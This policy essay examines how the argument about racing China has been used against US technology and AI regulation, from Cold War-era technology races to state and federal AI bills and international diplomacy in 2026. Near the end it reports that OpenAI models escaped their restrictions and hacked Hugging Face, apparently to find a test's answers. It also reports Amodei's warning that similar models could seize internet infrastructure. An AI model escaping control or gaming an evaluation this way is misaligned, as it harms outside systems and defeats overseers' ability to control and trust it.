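In November 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, warned Kennedy that without an American rival the United States could lose 50,000 jobs and billions of dollars as its airlines bought foreign aircraft. In June 1963 Pan American, the leading American international airline, took options on Concorde. The next day Kennedy announced that the United States would develop a better supersonic airliner.

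The US government agreed to pay most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner and chose Boeing to build it. Boeing's design, the 2707, was meant to carry more than twice as many passengers as Concorde and fly considerably faster. Supporters argued that supersonic flight was coming, that foreigners would build the aircraft if Americans did not, and that the leader would win a huge market. Many people now make the same argument about AI. President Richard Nixon continued the project in 1969 and said he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport.

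Both rival aircraft had flown by March 1969, when Concorde made its first flight two months after the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144. The dispute was over whether a supersonic airliner was worth having. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave behind it, which people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance by producing booms over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of the residents it questioned said they could not learn to live with them. If countries banned supersonic flight over land, airlines could use the aircraft at full speed only on ocean routes. It would also burn much more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet.

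Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, led the opposition in Congress and asked why private investors would not pay for the airliner if it was going to be so profitable. Environmental groups campaigned against the noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had led a White House review of the project and recommended canceling it, testified against it. On 24 March 1971 the Senate refused further money by 51 votes to 46, after a similar vote in the House. By then the government had spent about $1 billion, and Boeing never completed a prototype.

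Concorde entered service in 1976 and was a technical success but a commercial failure. Pan American and the other American airlines with options to buy it had given them up, and the rise in oil prices after 1973 had made its fuel consumption more expensive. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, bought it for regular service, operating 14 aircraft in total. Britain and France had expected in 1962 to spend around £150 million on development and eventually spent more than £1 billion. An Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, killing 113 people, and both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003. The Tu-144, which had been the first supersonic airliner to fly, did even worse, carrying passengers for only about seven months.

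Congress was therefore probably right to let Europe win. The 2707 might have been more economical than Concorde because it was larger, but it would have had the same problems with sonic booms and oil prices. The cancellation hurt Boeing's workers in Seattle, who were already losing jobs because airlines had cut orders. But the United States kept its lead in airliners, which came from subsonic jets such as the Boeing 747.

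The serious European challenge came from Airbus, a consortium that France and Germany established in 1970 to build a conventional wide-bodied jet. By 2003 it was delivering more airliners than Boeing. Concorde arguably helped Airbus by teaching European companies to build aircraft together. Washington had correctly foreseen a European competitor, but the supersonic airliner it backed would not have met the challenge, because Airbus succeeded with aircraft that were cheap to operate.

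The US government is again treating supersonic flight as a matter of national leadership. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and in June 2025 Trump directed the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban in an executive order titled *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*.

### Japan in the 1980s

The fear of Japan had a stronger basis than the fear of a missile gap. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips, and Intel had left that business. In 1986 Japan passed the United States in its share of the overall world semiconductor market. Many Americans expected the same to happen in computers.

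In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year program to build computers that could reason. The plan was to write knowledge down as logical rules and run them on many processors at once. The computers were meant to understand ordinary language and give expert advice. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their book *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could take over the computer industry this way, and called for a national American response.

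The Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s after Japan had spent about $400 million. Its researchers had built working parallel computers and trained many engineers, but almost nobody wanted to buy the machines. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that specialized ones offered little advantage, and writing enough rules to capture human knowledge had proved much harder than expected. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners.

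The American military responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA (formerly ARPA) started in 1983. Its managers cited the Japanese project when they asked Congress for money, and they spent about $1 billion over the next decade. They promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots and the Navy a battle management system. The initiative paid for useful work on parallel computers, chips and robotics, but it came nowhere near general machine intelligence, and DARPA cut back its AI research in the late 1980s. Both governments had backed similar ideas about AI that did not work well enough. The race gave them a reason to spend more on those ideas but did not help them find out whether the ideas were right.

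American companies also wanted to do research together, as Japanese companies did with their government's encouragement. But they feared antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors and lets injured parties sue for three times their losses. Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to reduce this risk. Under the act, courts must weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition rather than treat it as automatically illegal. Companies that notify the government of a venture can be sued only for actual losses.

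The act did relax a rule to compete with a foreign country, but only modestly. Price fixing remained illegal, and a company had to disclose its venture to get the full protection. Hundreds of ventures have registered, and in 1993 Congress extended the act to joint production. It is hard to say how many would have gone ahead without the act. The best known, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Texas, formed before it passed. The corporation brought together American computer and chip companies to respond to the Fifth Generation project. It never produced the breakthroughs they hoped for and began to close in 2000.

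SEMATECH, a consortium of 14 American chip companies, was a more expensive response to a better-founded fear. It began in 1987, and the Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year while the members paid a similar amount. It first planned to develop better chipmaking methods itself, but soon concentrated on helping American suppliers of chipmaking equipment. The United States regained the largest share of the world chip market around 1993. SEMATECH gave up federal funding in 1996 and later admitted foreign members.

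SEMATECH's supporters often credit it with the American chip industry's recovery, and it probably did help the equipment makers. But other things changed at the same time. Japan had agreed in 1986 to stop selling chips below cost and to open its market. South Korean companies took much of the memory business from Japan, and Intel prospered by making processors for personal computers. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in the 1990s that SEMATECH led its members to spend less on their own research. They thought the members might be duplicating less work, which would be a benefit but would also give companies a good reason to fund the consortium without a subsidy.

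### What these contests had in common, and how AI differs

Each alarm began with a real achievement, or at least a serious plan, but went beyond the evidence. Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, and Americans inferred that it would soon have hundreds. Concorde could fly, so officials expected airlines to buy it. Japan excelled at making memory chips, but that was weak evidence that it could build a machine that reasoned. Public debate focused on who was ahead, when it often mattered more how many missiles the rival was building or whether anyone would want the product.

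Fear of a rival also helped people promote things they already wanted. Supporters of an education bill presented it as a defense bill, and the Air Force used the fear to argue for more missiles. Even so, ARPA's network and the student loans were probably worth far more than they cost, and Congress might not have paid for either without Sputnik. Defenders of the race framing can reasonably argue that democracies neglect long-term research until something frightens them. But fear helped good and bad projects alike, so a project's usefulness in a race is a poor guide to its overall value.

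These contests offer little precedent for citing a race as a reason to reject regulation in general. The government responded mainly with public spending. The biggest exception was the 1984 act, which changed a specific rule that discouraged joint research and left the rest of antitrust law in place.

Private money matters much more in AI. Business paid for 31% of American research and development in 1964 and 75% in 2022, according to NCSES. Private investment in American AI was $109 billion in 2024, roughly twice NASA's budget at its peak, which Kantor and Whalley put at $51 billion in 2021 prices. Private investors have more reason than a government to ask whether anyone will buy the product. But Congress could stop the supersonic airliner by refusing to pay for it, whereas it would have to pass a new law to slow most AI development. People who cite the race to oppose federal regulation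 therefore get their way whenever Congress does nothing, while Boeing's supporters needed a majority every year.

Software also spreads much faster than missiles or aircraft. A country that fell behind in missiles needed years to build factories and launch sites. When DeepSeek released R1, which Andreessen called a "Sputnik moment", American engineers could download the model and read how the company had trained it, whereas they had no such access to Sputnik's rocket. This makes it easier to catch up in AI and harder to stay ahead, although the chips that run the models are still difficult to make. Anyone can also test a public model, which makes a rival's progress easier to check. But companies can keep their strongest models private, and satellite photographs can't reveal them.

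## The China argument against American laws on technology

American companies have used the China argument against proposed laws since at least 2018, when the proposals were more about privacy and monopoly than AI. They have since used it against state safety laws, federal oversight of frontier models and limits on the use of copyrighted work. Many of the proposals they opposed failed, but usually for reasons that had little to do with China. California and New York passed AI safety laws in 2025 despite the argument.

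### Privacy and antitrust

The Senate hearing at which Zuckerberg said that Facebook could have arisen "mostly in America" was mainly about privacy. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. According to the U.S. Senate record, Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, warned that Congress might overregulate and asked which new laws would help and which would not. Zuckerberg suggested requiring companies to explain simply what they do with people's data and to give users complete control over it. He also thought companies should get special consent for features such as face recognition. But he said American companies still had to be able to innovate, or "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", as VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems* reported.

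Critics usually quote only the end of that answer. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that opposes concentrated power in the technology industry, presents it as a warning against consent requirements, although Zuckerberg had just endorsed one. He did have a direct interest in the subject, because Facebook users in Illinois were suing the company for collecting their facial data without consent.

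Zuckerberg's fear of Chinese competitors also had some basis. SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company, had just raised $600 million and was worth $3 billion. But VentureBeat attributed the strength of such companies partly to their work with the Chinese government, which had a database of its citizens' faces. Looser consent rules in America would not have given Facebook anything comparable. Illinois kept its law, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle the case. In 2021 the company switched off face recognition on its social network.

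According to AI Now, companies and security officials invoked the race with China to oppose new rules on antitrust and data privacy, and to ask for government support through industrial policy. Zuckerberg's notes for the same hearing, which a photographer captured, included a reply to use if he was asked about breaking up Facebook, that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that people worried about the size of American technology companies but also realized that China would not break up its own. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded after his federal commission closed, described technology platforms as "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore", which suggests that breaking them up would weaken the United States against its rivals.

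The argument became more detailed in 2021, when members of the House proposed several bills to limit the power of the largest platforms. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, argued in a paper that the bills threatened national security. It warned that one bill could force American companies to share data with foreign ones, and that others would restrict American companies' mergers but not those of their foreign rivals. Twelve former security officials then made a similar case in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or otherwise linked to large technology companies.

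These objections were more useful than a general warning about China, because Congress could answer them by changing the bills. Senators amended one bill in 2022 so that it could cover TikTok, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance. The main bills still failed without a floor vote. Heavy lobbying, a crowded calendar and a dispute over how the bills would affect the moderation of online speech contributed, and it is hard to say how much the security argument added.

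The executive branch rejected the argument. President Biden declared in his July 2021 order on competition that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization." The Trump administration had already sued Google for illegally monopolizing search, and the Biden administration continued the case and won it in 2024.

In July 2022 a House committee approved a federal privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. That September a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, warned that the bill could hurt American companies during a "global race with China to lead the world in AI". The bill stalled largely because Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker, and other Californians did not want it to override their state's stronger law.

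Sandberg was right that China did not break up its largest companies, but it did restrict them. In 2021 it fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power and adopted a national privacy law, which the United States still lacks. AI Now points out that these measures are hard to reconcile with descriptions of China as a place without rules. Chinese companies faced serious legal constraints while American companies were citing Chinese companies' freedom as an argument against American laws. Some scholars think Beijing was mainly reasserting political control over private companies, so the crackdown doesn't show that strict rules are harmless.

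### The American Edge Project

Facebook, now called Meta, also paid another organization to make the argument. According to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, the company gave $38 million to the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, in the group's 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* inferred from financial records that Facebook was the group's only funder at first. It also found that American Edge had recruited former officials from both parties and given grants to at least a third of the organizations in its coalition, some of which then opposed antitrust bills. American Edge received another $47.5 million in 2021 and 2022, but it could legally keep the source secret.

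In 2024 the group turned to AI. Between February and June it spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook advertisements, which between 6 and 7.5 million people saw. Many warned that China would overtake the United States, and one described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". The group urged people to write to their representatives but did not name the bills they should oppose. This makes it impossible to check whether the regulation would help China, because the effect of a law depends on what it requires.

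Doug Kelly, the group's chief executive, told Transformer that China had a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader, and that intelligence officials had long warned of the consequences. The rivalry and the warnings are real, but Meta was also letting people around the world, including in China, download its Llama models. The company could argue that this helped American technology spread, but the practice is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a modest American safety rule would give China the lead.

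### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, was the most ambitious American AI safety bill of its time. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, designed it for models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to keep their models from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack costing at least $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke these rules.

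The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Among the other opponents, OpenAI thought that the federal government should handle risks to national security, and some academics and open-source programmers worried that a developer would be responsible for what strangers did with a model after downloading and modifying it. Supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. After some amendments, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

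The claim about China was strongest for models that anyone can download. If legal risk had discouraged Meta from publishing such models, programmers around the world might have built their products on Chinese ones instead. The claim was weaker for companies that kept their models on their own computers. The largest American developers had already promised the White House they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release, so the bill would have turned much of their stated practice into law. Leaving California wouldn't have exempted them, since Wiener intended the bill to cover any company that did business in the state.

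Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and his message did not mention China. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models based on their cost and size rather than the danger of their uses. The rules could miss a small model that helped run an electricity grid, yet would apply to a large one even when it did simple tasks. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security.

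Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave that objection some support when it reported spending far less than $100 million on R1, a model that rivaled OpenAI's. This suggested that the bill covered too little.

Competition may still have influenced Newsom. Earlier that month he had publicly worried about a chilling effect on the industry, and he noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he attributed that success to the state's universities, diverse workforce and intellectual freedom, and did not mention light regulation. He also promised to work on another bill, which suggests he did not think every state safety law would end the country's lead.

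### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the vetoed bill's annual audits, shutdown requirement and general duty of reasonable care. A group of experts that Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended an approach based on transparency. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

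Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which both houses passed by large margins in June 2025. The original version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that removed this prohibition and brought it closer to SB 53, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

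Opponents had used the China argument throughout the year. Kelly of American Edge said a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would give China a chance to surge ahead. The leaders of Leading the Future, a political fund with money from the AI industry, said the RAISE Act would help China win the AI race, and they named Bores as their first target when he ran for Congress.

The China argument did not stop either law, but the industry's overall opposition probably helped weaken both. The provisions that were dropped were the ones most likely to delay a release or expose a company to a large lawsuit. Publishing a safety plan that a company has already written is a small burden, so it became much less believable that the law would make the United States lose the race. Illinois had adopted its own frontier safety law by mid-2026.

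### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, was the main federal rule for frontier models. It used the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make companies share safety test results with the government before releasing very capable models (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing*, 2026). Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

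Sacks treated R1 as proof that the repeal was right, but R1 could not have been the reason for the repeal, which Republicans had already promised in their July 2024 platform. They complained that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Biden was just as committed to beating China. In his farewell address, which Abiri quotes, he called for safeguards but also insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. He and Trump disagreed about whether the order would hurt America's chances.

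The new administration asked the public for advice on an AI Action Plan. OpenAI's March 2025 submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, by Transformer's count. OpenAI used the rivalry to argue for faster data center construction, wider government use of AI and freedom to train models on copyrighted work. It also asked for relief from state AI laws.

OpenAI has applied the argument to copyright. While newspapers and authors were suing it for training on their work without permission, the company claimed that the training was fair use, an exception in copyright law. It warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had free access to data and American companies did not. Chinese developers probably do largely ignore American copyright. But a court could order companies to pay for books without banning their use, and the largest developers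 can afford to pay. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books and went on releasing frontier models.

In May 2025 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing on winning the AI race. He contrasted America's light regulation of the early internet with Europe's heavier rules and said that America had to beat China. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" and said that requiring government approval for new models would be disastrous. Two years earlier he had suggested to another Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most powerful models.

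Witnesses at those earlier hearings had also cited China as a reason for Congress to hold back on regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, names "AI nationalism" as one of the ideas that shaped them. Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, urged senators not to adopt the kind of regulation China had. Sandberg had argued nearly the reverse, warning against restraining American companies because China was not restraining its own. Someone who accepted both arguments would oppose American rules whether or not China regulated its own companies.

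The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opened by saying that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. It told federal agencies to remove rules that held AI back and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend some federal money, though it accepted that states could pass "prudent" laws. Most of the plan concerned other things, such as building data centers, exporting American technology and getting the government to use more AI. Despite framing AI as a race, the plan also supported some oversight, recommending that federal experts test frontier models for national security risks.

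### The attempts to block state laws

The most direct attempt to turn the China argument into law was a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House included it in Trump's tax and spending bill in May 2025. In the Senate, Cruz tied it to federal money for broadband. He tried to save it by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, offering her a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and musicians. She withdrew from the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

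The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed, so the vote doesn't show how many senators had wanted a moratorium. But the argument had failed to unite even the president's own party. Cruz listed China among those who hated the moratorium, but many Republican governors and attorneys general opposed it because they wanted states to be able to protect children, consumers and artists. They could believe everything Cruz said about China and still think that ten years was too long to go without such laws.

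Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts that supporters of preemption then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, but that attempt also failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump issued the executive order that presented freedom from cumbersome regulation as necessary for American dominance. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband program from the states that had them.

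An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits and money. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the plan. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

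### The postponed order of May 2026

In the spring of 2026 the administration began to worry about what frontier models could do. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that banks feared for their security. White House officials drafted an order under which developers would voluntarily give the government their most capable models between 14 and 90 days before release, so that agencies could check them for risks to banks, utilities and other essential services.

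Trump canceled the signing ceremony on 21 May, a few hours before it was due to start. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). This is the clearest case of the China argument stopping a particular rule, because Trump had the power to decide and gave the argument as his reason that day. It was a surprising rule to stop, since participation would have been voluntary for companies.

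The victory lasted less than two weeks. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that by 2 June Trump had issued an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. That maximum was a third of what officials had first proposed, so the objection seems to have shortened the review without preventing it. In September Trump was again playing down the need to check AI development and saying he did not want to give up the country's edge over China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

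### The federal bills of 2026

Two days after the new order appeared, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined preemption of state laws with federal rules. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them.

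The federal rules would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several ways such as a cyberattack. Companies would have had to publish plans for managing these risks and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. SB 53, the state law that the draft would have displaced, requires no audits, so the draft was stricter in this respect.

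Labor unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). As a single bill, it would also have had to pass through as many as eight House committees.

The sponsors therefore divided it. Eleven bills on subjects such as research and education cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with support from both parties. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal AI rules yet proposed. The bill came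 just after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its restrictions and broken into other computer systems.

Obernolte promoted the FRONTIER Act as a way to protect Americans from catastrophe and to "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). He uses the idea of a race to support regulation. A single clear national standard might slow companies less than several state laws would, and a serious accident could damage the industry more than an audit would. Both claims are plausible, although Obernolte would also have needed an argument like this to win over Republicans who dislike interfering with business.

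### Super PACs and the 2026 election

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the elections of November 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future in August 2025. A super PAC is a political fund that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million and promised to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Transformer. Meta set up two super PACs of its own, one for California. Money also went to the other side, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to a group supporting AI safeguards.

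The Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. This suggests that the super PACs did not keep AI off the agenda. But the question combined AI with data centers, which many people dislike because of noise or electricity prices, and a voter could say that AI mattered without wanting more regulation. The poll also does not show what voters thought about China.

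The election has already led Trahan to start rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require companies to disclose when they use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will still need some Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. New laws may come sooner from the states, where Democrats now hold 30 governorships.

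Democrats still support the idea of American leadership. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which aims to reduce AI's dangers while preserving that leadership.

### Commercial interests and security concerns

Commercial interests clearly helped to spread the China argument. *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces how technology companies used the race to seek military contracts and weaker regulation, and how some also used it to support export controls. Elsewhere, Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

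Liu's article in Transformer, based on the paper, describes an early example from OpenAI. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, which sold AI services to the Pentagon, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement after Trump's inauguration to tell him that America "Must Win the AI War".

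But the article also accepts that some people who make the argument are sincere, and there is good evidence for this. Many national security officials feared Chinese technology before AI companies had much to gain from such fears. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first, yet his company supported SB 53. In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership and lost business as a result. Someone who only wanted an excuse to avoid regulation would not have done either.

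Both sides have interests in this debate. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. AI Now wants stronger antitrust enforcement, so it had a reason to discredit an argument against such enforcement.

Checking whether people apply the argument when it hurts their own business is fairer than looking for motives. Meta did not apply it when it published its models for anyone to use, and neither did Nvidia when it argued that America would win by selling more chips abroad. Anthropic did when it gave up Chinese customers. But this tests only sincerity, and Amodei could be sincere and still be wrong about China.

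### The race as a reason for more control

Companies that promote the race to avoid regulation may end up with more government involvement than they wanted. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that treating digital technology as a national security matter encourages the government to keep foreigners out of the market, and even to review and license American AI. Biden's use of the Defense Production Act supports this view, because a national defense law let him demand test results. Trump's order of June 2026, under which the government asks to see models before their release, also supports it. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* emphasizes that the link to national security also brings American AI companies government patronage. A company that accepts this support on the grounds that its models are strategic assets will find it hard to object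 when officials want to inspect them.

TikTok shows how this can work. In April 2024 Congress required ByteDance to sell the app's American business or face a ban, mainly because China's government might use it to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. While Congress was still considering a ban, critics cited by the AI Now Institute had pointed out that China could buy much of the same information from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details. In the package that included the TikTok law, Congress forbade brokers to sell sensitive data to China and other hostile countries, but they could still sell it to almost anyone else.

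## The China argument against international rules and slower development

Opponents of a domestic AI law can argue that China would not slow down in turn. That argument is weaker against an international agreement, because China would accept the same limits. Opponents then need another argument, for example that China might cheat and get away with it, or that equal limits might hurt the leading country more than the one behind. Some also object to giving foreigners any say over American technology, and that objection would apply even if China had no AI industry. President Trump has relied mainly on the American lead and on opposition to foreign control.

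### Paris, the G20 and the United Nations

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's position at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He warned against paralyzing the technology with regulation, and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement on AI, as Stan (2026) recalls in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. China signed it. The statement was not binding, so China gave up little by signing, and the United States did not protect its companies from any real delay by refusing. Vance also complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. This complaint was commercial and mostly about Europe, whose rules also apply to Chinese companies that sell there.

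On 1 September 2026 the United States opened a two-day G20 meeting in North Carolina. A White House official said beforehand that the United States would ask members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, promoted a document called the Carolina Principles, whose signatories agreed to avoid writing entirely new regulations for AI and to concentrate on rules for "novel" situations. Kratsios told reporters that China had signed, but he did not give them a copy, and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Indian Express.

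If Kratsios is right, the United States and China have already agreed on AI regulation, but only to do less of it, and verifying that promise would not require inspectors. A promise to avoid entirely new rules would also leave China's existing ones in place.

Trump was blunter at the United Nations on 22 September, where he compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about global warming and said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had just urged the United States and China to hold talks on AI like those between Washington and Moscow at the height of the Cold War (The Standard, *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully*). The leaders of more than 20 countries, mostly European, had also called for binding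 safety measures, which neither the United States nor China supported.

### What Trump said in Shenzhen

Trump returned to the subject on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China. News agencies disagree about one word he used. Bloomberg's report, published in Business Standard as *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". AFP's report in Hürriyet Daily News (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". Bloomberg's wording would rule out strong American laws, while AFP's would rule out only rules from abroad.

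"Globalist" is probably correct. The Daily Jagran's *APEC 2026* (2026) reproduces a longer transcription that the Indian news agency ANI published from the American networks' shared footage, and it also has "globalist". Trump had also used the word at the United Nations. But in every version he went on to oppose "anything to control" or stifle AI, so the choice of word changes his position less than it first seems to.

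In the same speech Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said that its "bad elements" needed careful management. His administration accepts international controls on AI when American officials write them. Days before the speech, it had moved to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced American chips in data centers in other countries.

### The employees' letter

OpenAI models escaped their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models, apparently because they expected to find the answers to a test there. OpenAI disclosed this in July 2026, and the following week 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

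The signers warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. They accepted much of the China argument, writing that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. But they concluded that the competitors needed a way to slow down together, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to do this.

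The letter asked for the means to slow AI development, not for a slowdown itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this let people sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and senior researchers at Meta and Google. Some signers had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea.

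### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked for an actual slowdown. One reason Amodei gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought a more capable group of models that behaved as badly could do enormous damage, and might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure within 6 to 12 months.

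He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. Now he thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

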